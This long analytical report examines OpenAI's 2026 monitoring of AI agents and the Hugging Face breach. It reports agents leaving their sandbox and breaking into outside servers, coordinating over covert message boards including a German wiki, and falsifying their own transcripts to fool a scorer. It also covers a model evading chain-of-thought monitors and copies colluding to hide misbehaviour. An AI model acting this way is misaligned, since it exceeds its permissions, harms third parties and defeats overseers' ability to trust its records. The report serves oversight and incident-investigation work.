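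The new monitor follows the whole session as it runs. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This removes most of the delay, but it leaves the decision to the employee who wants the task finished. In March, the moderate alerts went to specialists. OpenAI does not say whether specialists also receive the new alerts.

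### Replaying the old cases

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much it proves. OpenAI does not report the number of environments or the share of actions caught, and it graded the severity itself. It also notes that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Suppose OpenAI replayed 20 cases, the model misbehaved in 12 of them and the monitor caught all 12. A monitor that normally misses a fifth of such actions would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. OpenAI could also run the monitor over the original transcripts, which needs no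 reconstruction, but that would not show what the model does after a pause.

The missed actions deserve more attention than their "low severity" grade suggests. In one case the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another it explored running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. The first is clearly a near-miss, though the grade may be fair because the damage might have stayed on one machine. But if reviewers grade such events by what happened instead of what could have happened, analysts looking for patterns may never see them.

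OpenAI restored limited access after the replay. In its July post, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is another zero count reported without the number of sessions or the monitor's recall. OpenAI had also been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often, so it would need to repeat the replay after every substantial change.

### Replay on a larger scale

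*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic replay that OpenAI uses before it releases a model. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team uses the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the real rate.

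Their main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. But when the team forecast 20 rates for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

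The worst forecast was for a habit of using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. OpenAI's replay of the research model had the same weakness, so it may underestimate how often a failure occurs in real use by a similar factor.

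Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 transcripts of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only versions of network services.

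A judge model then tried to distinguish the real continuation of each session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids. The team used only sessions for which it had a complete copy of the code, so the result may not hold for more unusual work.

Even a faithful replay can miss rare failures. In a separate audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT responses after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that this ruled out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurred in more than 0.00286% of responses, or about 20 cases in the sample. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, which is the same optimistic assumption as 100% recall in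 the table above. The team also points out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million (the chance is about one in ten).

OpenAI used this kind of simulation before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In simulated internal coding work, Sol took more "severity 3" actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these, according to the security company NeuralTrust, as behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples include deleting stored data without approval and disabling a monitoring system. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports that Sol sometimes lied to users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, acknowledges the increase but describes the absolute rates as low.

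OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

### When the number of flags falls

METR (2026) credited OpenAI's internal monitoring with finding incidents before Sol's release, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It also warned that a sharp fall in such behaviour in later models could mean that they had learnt to evade detection.

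By September this warning was relevant to an OpenAI model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. These findings weaken OpenAI's argument from March that a model's reasoning would reveal its plans.

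OpenAI thinks Astra really is better behaved. It points to other tests in which the model broke fewer security and safety restrictions, and notes that the evasion occurred mainly when testers asked for it. The number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaves less or the monitor misses more. If Sol misbehaved in 100 sessions and the monitor recognised 80% of them, it would raise 80 flags. Astra would produce 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 sessions and the monitor recognised 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 and the monitor recognised 40%. OpenAI could distinguish the two cases by instructing both models to attempt the same set of forbidden actions and comparing how many the monitor catches.

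After the Hugging Face attack in July, which arose in evaluations that the March system did not cover, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The monitor pages people who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted access at first, then made it more widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

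## The Hugging Face attack: early warnings that did not reach the responders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The AI agents taking the test left their sandbox, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

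The records in this case come from tests and training runs, not from public use. OpenAI's monitors already covered most of its staff's coding sessions, under the system it described in March, and many of its training runs. None of them ran on this test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. Even so, weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI saw parts of what the agents were doing.

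| Date | What the agents had done | Who at OpenAI knew | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note for other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | 60 |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team, at around this time | 46 |
| 27 June | Set off a network security alert | On-call response staff | 14 |
| 5 July | Overloaded a shared service and taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 |

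### A note in May

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it had no permitted way to get. It left a note on a shared internal service that agents use to download software, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service gradually became an improvised message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone.

Four days earlier, another agent with an impossible task had tried to reach the internet and failed. The impossible task was the obvious cause of this near-miss, and the same cause was likely to recur. To notice it, a pattern-analysis team would have needed the transcripts of training runs and a fairly broad question, such as whether the agent had tried to reach anything outside its task. A search based on that question would have found both May transcripts.

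By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found instances of forbidden internet access. The team had these two facts, the most important ones, more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told, so it is unclear whether the team could have stopped the training run itself.

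Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The event was still relevant to a team that collects near-misses, because it showed that a stuck agent might use a stranger's account and that Hugging Face might be affected. An analyst would have needed to write it up, naming Hugging Face, and send it to the security staff as well as the project's researchers.

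### The June alert

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the test that the July attack later came from, and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

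The right decision was less obvious at the time than it is now. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, so a responder who sees its agents probing a network may reasonably think the test is working. The alert would have looked much more serious to a responder who knew of the May observation that agents using a message board had also reached the internet. A searchable file of past anomalies might have been enough, because the responder could have searched for "message board" and found the earlier case.

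A pattern-analysis team could have gone on to search the other test and training transcripts for the same board. The on-call staff had to decide about one run and had little reason to ask how many other runs had used the board, or for how long.

### A repair that cleared the board

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the shared service and caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. It brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

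This was a quick and sensible response to an ordinary security fault, but it left the agents' behaviour unexplained, and the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, so the evidence survived, but anyone inspecting the new service would have found no messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or why the messages between agents mattered. That is surprising, since on-call staff had identified the board only eight days earlier. Either nobody told the leaders about the finding, or they were told in a way that did not convey its importance.

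The repair also did not change the research model, which had been in training while agents had access to the board and the internet. Tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times UTC), agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had started a new board.

Before the restart, an analyst would have needed the model's training transcripts as well as the service's logs, and some influence over the decision to resume. After the restart, the analyst could have searched the first day's transcripts for messages between agents that were supposed to work separately. The first message appeared on the new board about 60 hours before the breach, so even a daily search would have left time to stop the test.

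### Two companies investigate one attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk.) Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, although Hugging Face had the attacker's traces and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. If someone had searched OpenAI's network records for unusual traffic to Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, the two companies might have found the link three days sooner.

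OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, after a security tool detected unusual use of credentials. At 14:43, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. Responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37.

On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The companies realised only then that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a result of how its models pursued difficult tasks.

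OpenAI's two August publications differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it does not establish what happened to the May observation.

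### Rising curves in the training records

After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of transcripts from tests and training to find out whether the research model had shown similar behaviour before.

In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. They did this mostly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Some then completed the task by the forbidden route and received full marks, which reinforced the behaviour. One agent was meant to recreate a program from its behaviour, but it obtained the original and copied it.

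The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious ones, in which agents shared data or answers, rose sharply from a low level. A team that counted all the messages together would have seen no trend. To see the rise, it would have had to grade each message by severity, much as the European flight-data forum grades terrain warnings.

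OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. An analyst could have used this before the attack to decide which transcripts to read first. The finding also suggests a remedy, and OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of continuing to look for a way to complete it.

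The transcripts were good evidence for this work, even though agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it found affected the logs its monitors read, and that the agents wrote openly about the attempts in their chain of thought.

It is less clear that anyone would have acted on these curves in June. OpenAI chose what to measure after it knew about the attack. A team working before the attack might have tracked a hundred kinds of behaviour and would have seen some of them rise by chance, as an airline does when it tracks a hundred event rates. The team would have had to guess which rising curve mattered. Missing tools and forbidden probing would have been a good guess, but other curves might have looked just as worrying.

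### Why hindsight flatters a monitor

OpenAI claims that if the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in August had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had expanded that system since the attack, so the claim does not show what July's monitors would have done if they had been switched on.

OpenAI had also used what its investigators learnt to improve the monitor's recall for the specific kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It made these improvements for the retrospective search and does not say how many were in the system behind the one-day claim. This matters because testing a monitor on a past event is informative only if the monitor could have failed the test.

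Suppose one monitor detects 90% of such attacks and another detects 30%. If both are run on the July transcripts for the first time, the better monitor is three times as likely to catch the attack, so a catch is evidence that a monitor is good. But if engineers first adjust each monitor until it catches the July attack, both will pass and the test can't distinguish between them. OpenAI's test probably falls between these two cases, because the engineers improved recall for general types of behaviour and may not have adjusted anything to fit this particular attack.

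A replay of an attack also doesn't measure false alarms. Engineers could make a monitor catch every July message by having it page someone whenever one agent appears to address another. But that monitor might send hundreds of needless pages a day during ordinary tests, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. To check for this, OpenAI would need to report how many alerts the same settings produce in a normal week.

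The claim also depends on what people do after an alert. On 27 June, the security tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to the right test, but the test continued.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a newer replay. In the replay, monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. According to the technical report, however, the agents got back onto the internet more than 76 hours before the first breach, so the replay probably started from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, the alert would have come almost two days after agents first got back online. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* notes that the company did this reconstruction itself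 and that no independent validation has appeared.

An event in September was a better test, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it beforehand. A model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to pause its frontier training for 11 days. This single success can't be used to estimate how many other escapes the monitors miss.

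### Who must act, and how quickly

Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI's plan for later incidents followed on 26 August and directly addressed the failures of May to July.

OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, according to severity. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the internal team had seen in May. The rules will also name the teams that must respond and the people who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Under such rules, a named person would have had to approve the resumption of tests on 7 July.

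The monitors now notify both security and research staff. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Once paged, responders have a separate 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they have the power to end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

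In June, the on-call staff were deciding whether there was enough reason to stop. Under the new pause rule, they would have had to stop unless they could prove that nothing was wrong, and they had already confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, the rule would have required the agents to stop by 13:03, even if OpenAI had used both half-hours in full. That was an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

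The rule's effect still depends largely on how people interpret it. It covers only the most severe alerts, and the June alert might have received a lower grade. A responder might also repeat the June decision within the permitted 30 minutes, calling an alert false because the agents were "only" doing what a hacking test requires. OpenAI could reduce this risk by listing what the agents may access in each test, so that responders can check the activity against the list.

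Authority to stop a run is also of little use if the stopping mechanism fails. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in the autumn and criticised the company for fixing problems only after they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

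The August plan focuses on responding to an alert within minutes. It does not describe a shared register where responders could look up what colleagues had seen six weeks earlier, although the rules on escalating employees' observations might lead to one.

### The Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

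In both accounts, separate leaders are now responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and they report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on self-improving AI. Some summaries leave out the dispute, including the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database that presents the dissolution as fact.

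The reorganisation can't have caused the missed warnings, because it came after them. There is also no published evidence that the Preparedness team had been responsible for answering alerts or stopping tests. OpenAI's August plan assigns those jobs to security, safety and research staff. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff from across the company, still oversees the rules on dangerous capabilities, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security as a whole.

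In TNW's view, the change did remove a single team that could see all the risks together. TNW also gives the counterargument that people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and that experts may achieve more when they work beside the engineers. The division by subject suits this incident poorly, because the agents' behaviour was partly a cybersecurity problem and partly a fault in how the model had learnt to pursue its tasks. OpenAI itself concluded that such behaviour does not fit its usual categories. Someone who noticed another message board would need to know which leader to tell, so the new escalation rules matter more than they would have under one team.

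### Changes and disclosures since September

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published later that month, describes its offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Such findings are useful near-misses for a pattern-analysis team because staff were looking for them and could record them properly.

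Monitoring now covers every training run and test of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal use of Codex. Diario TI describes four stages:

- Small classifiers look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.
- A model reads the agent's recent reasoning, conversation and use of tools.
- Two investigating agents can read the agent's full history. One looks for cases that need immediate action, the other for behaviour worth studying.
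- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before it decides whether to alert a person.

The second investigating agent's work is the closest to pattern analysis. A failed attempt like the one on 8 May would need no emergency response, but it might now reach someone who studies why agents make such attempts. The comparison with network logs might have linked the July transcripts to Hugging Face much sooner.

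OpenAI sends the second stage a random 5% of the traffic that the first stage did not flag, which lets it estimate how many cases the classifiers miss. If the later stages found 3 real cases in that sample, the estimate for all the unflagged traffic would be about 60. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175 through chance alone, and the estimate leaves out any case that the later stages also miss.

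In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear when the group must do so.

Official inquiries may fill some of these gaps. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They want investigators to examine management's decisions and the design of the test environment, and they object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it directs attention to the models. Investigators who took this approach would ask who decided to run ExploitGym without the monitors, whom the internal team told in May, and who approved the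 restart on 7 July.

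## Outside investigators reading a company's transcripts

OpenAI let three outside researchers read transcripts of the tests behind the attack on Hugging Face while it was still working out what had happened. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, joined them under contract and is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misbehaving AI. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August.

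### Seven questions and eighteen days

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and any cooperation between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that a model first gained administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The message boards that agents had used in training since May fell outside the period, as did the agents' break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

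The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of incidents or how training had produced the behaviour, the two questions a pattern-analysis team would probably have started with.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. It did limit them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in their private version, and cut some context about how the research model had been trained. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

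METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which the researchers valued at about $400,000.

### What they had to read

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit it supplied transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a set that eventually came to about 285. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attackers behaved, but they don't reliably show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for any agent that had used the main board in the test. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in all.

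The researchers also had a copy of the board. Most of its 1.2 million relevant entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items that the researchers did not fully classify.

The team could measure its coverage because it had two records of the same events. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because most were missing small parts. A sample of 100 gives a rough answer. If 92 messages had matched, the true share could plausibly have been from 85% to 96%. Still, the test takes little work, and any team with two overlapping records could copy it.

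The transcripts did not include the times of individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. It also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

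### AI models as readers

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average were 3 million, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one. Reading all 1,300 would take more than a century of full-time work.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed other agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the researchers to inspect. At first the model's safeguards against cyber misuse interfered with analysing a cyberattack, so OpenAI provided a version without them. It also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

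The $400,000 is roughly $300 per transcript, although it also paid for analysing the messages and for repeated attempts. Clio's summaries cost about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so a company that can afford those summaries still can't investigate every agent run this closely.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. The researchers checked as much as they could by hand, but each check was slow because a short passage made little sense without the events around it. They therefore had to rely substantially on the AI readers.

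Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors. That is reasonable, because even if 60 spot checks found no mistakes, up to one episode in 20 could still contain an error.

The model also tended to favour the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another copy of the model wrote that the first might have made the episode sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Copies of a model tend to share its faults, so this review was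 less useful than one from a different model.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have. Critics considered this a basic flaw because the method would fail when models cover for one another, which is the situation that matters most. A partial remedy would be to have people and another company's model each read the same random sample of episodes in full. If the AI readers described those episodes much more kindly than the people did, the team would have some idea of how far to correct the AI descriptions of the other episodes.

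The numbers also depended on how the team worded its questions. A classifier that looked for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts found at least 20%. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring, were about 50%. For one chart of the messages, the team merged two categories because its classifier could not reliably distinguish them.

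Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. They also think that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the AI readers.

### How many agents, and what they wanted

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

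Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Joining was normal behaviour there, so an analyst who looked for a few unusual agents would have misunderstood the problem.

The investigation also suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, whereas early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described an attempt to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce a correct answer to any of the tasks. But the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the answer in the intended way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could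 have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

This affects what a company should fix. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the required way. Yet OpenAI's models had solved all but 22% of the tasks at least once, possibly because the scorer accepted answers they had reached another way.

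The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to the whole group, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the team picked at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to that agent. Someone reading a single transcript would see an agent following a request, and would have to read many transcripts to see who was organising the work.

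The evidence for the motive is good but indirect. It comes from what agents wrote in their reasoning and messages, and AI readers chose most of the passages the researchers saw. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness to help. The team could not investigate this because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope.

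### Logs that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

Every falsification the team found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' reasoning, where the team saw it, was about fooling the automatic scorer and did not mention people. But a more careful falsification would be harder to find, and the AI search behind the 7% figure missed several cases the researchers knew about, so the figure is a minimum.

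This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that its monitors' logs were unaffected, because a complete, unaltered log can still contain false information.

Investigators should therefore compare a transcript with records from elsewhere before relying on it. Hugging Face, for example, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis of the attack. If a transcript shows an agent waiting while Hugging Face's records show it sending commands, one of the two is wrong. Investigators can also check the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed little interest in altering, although later models may behave differently.

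The timing of the copy also matters. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the service that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the old messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. A company could avoid this doubt by continuously copying such records to storage that its agents cannot reach.

### The dispute over independence

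Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept the power to cut what the investigators wrote. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's goodwill for computing resources and for access to any later incident. The critics contrasted this with air accidents, where the NTSB needs no invitation from the airline and writes its own findings. Some wanted a law requiring AI companies to accept such an investigation after incidents above a certain severity. Others found the limits surprising but gave OpenAI credit for letting the team return twice.

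Wijk and colleagues had discussed the opposite risk in the report, that other companies might not invite outsiders if the first to do so came to regret it. They acknowledged that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiations over redactions, but they stood by their conclusions and thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early.

The report describes 700 attacking agents, falsified transcripts, and gaps in the data that OpenAI first supplied, which suggests that OpenAI did not remove everything embarrassing. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls favoured OpenAI, and the investigators admit that there was an incentive to favour it. The critics' strongest argument is about scope, because even perfect answers to the seven questions would not explain why OpenAI ran the test without monitors or what happened to the warnings in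 May and June.

One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), later made a broader argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, giving her own views rather than METR's. She warned against expecting outsiders to "verify" or "audit" safety claims when there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but an AI investigator mostly has to rely on judgement. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop unless other people can see the evidence behind such judgements.

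### What a root-cause investigation would need

In late July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. By then METR had documented 44 such incidents involving agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

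As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators should establish what the agents did, under which conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour or it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the company's planned fix addresses that cause.

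| What METR wants investigators to have | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
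| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests ablation, in which a company trains a model without part of the original training data and compares the results. If a model trained without the impossible tasks no longer looked for ways to cheat, that would be much stronger evidence of a cause than anything in the transcripts. However, ablation could be very expensive for a large model.

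METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI fit that description well, but they are a poor substitute for the longer inquiry METR would like to see next.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

METR got wider terms in September, when it agreed to investigate incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

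The most important improvement is probably access to transcripts from other periods. METR can look for earlier and milder versions of the same behaviour at Anthropic, whereas the team at OpenAI could not examine the warnings in May or check whether the attack was part of a pattern. The investigation was useful before METR had read anything, because staff assembling transcripts for it found some that Anthropic's own search had missed.

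In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

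Most evaluators will get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier will do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The companies still choose their own evaluators, so one of the main objections to the OpenAI investigation still applies.

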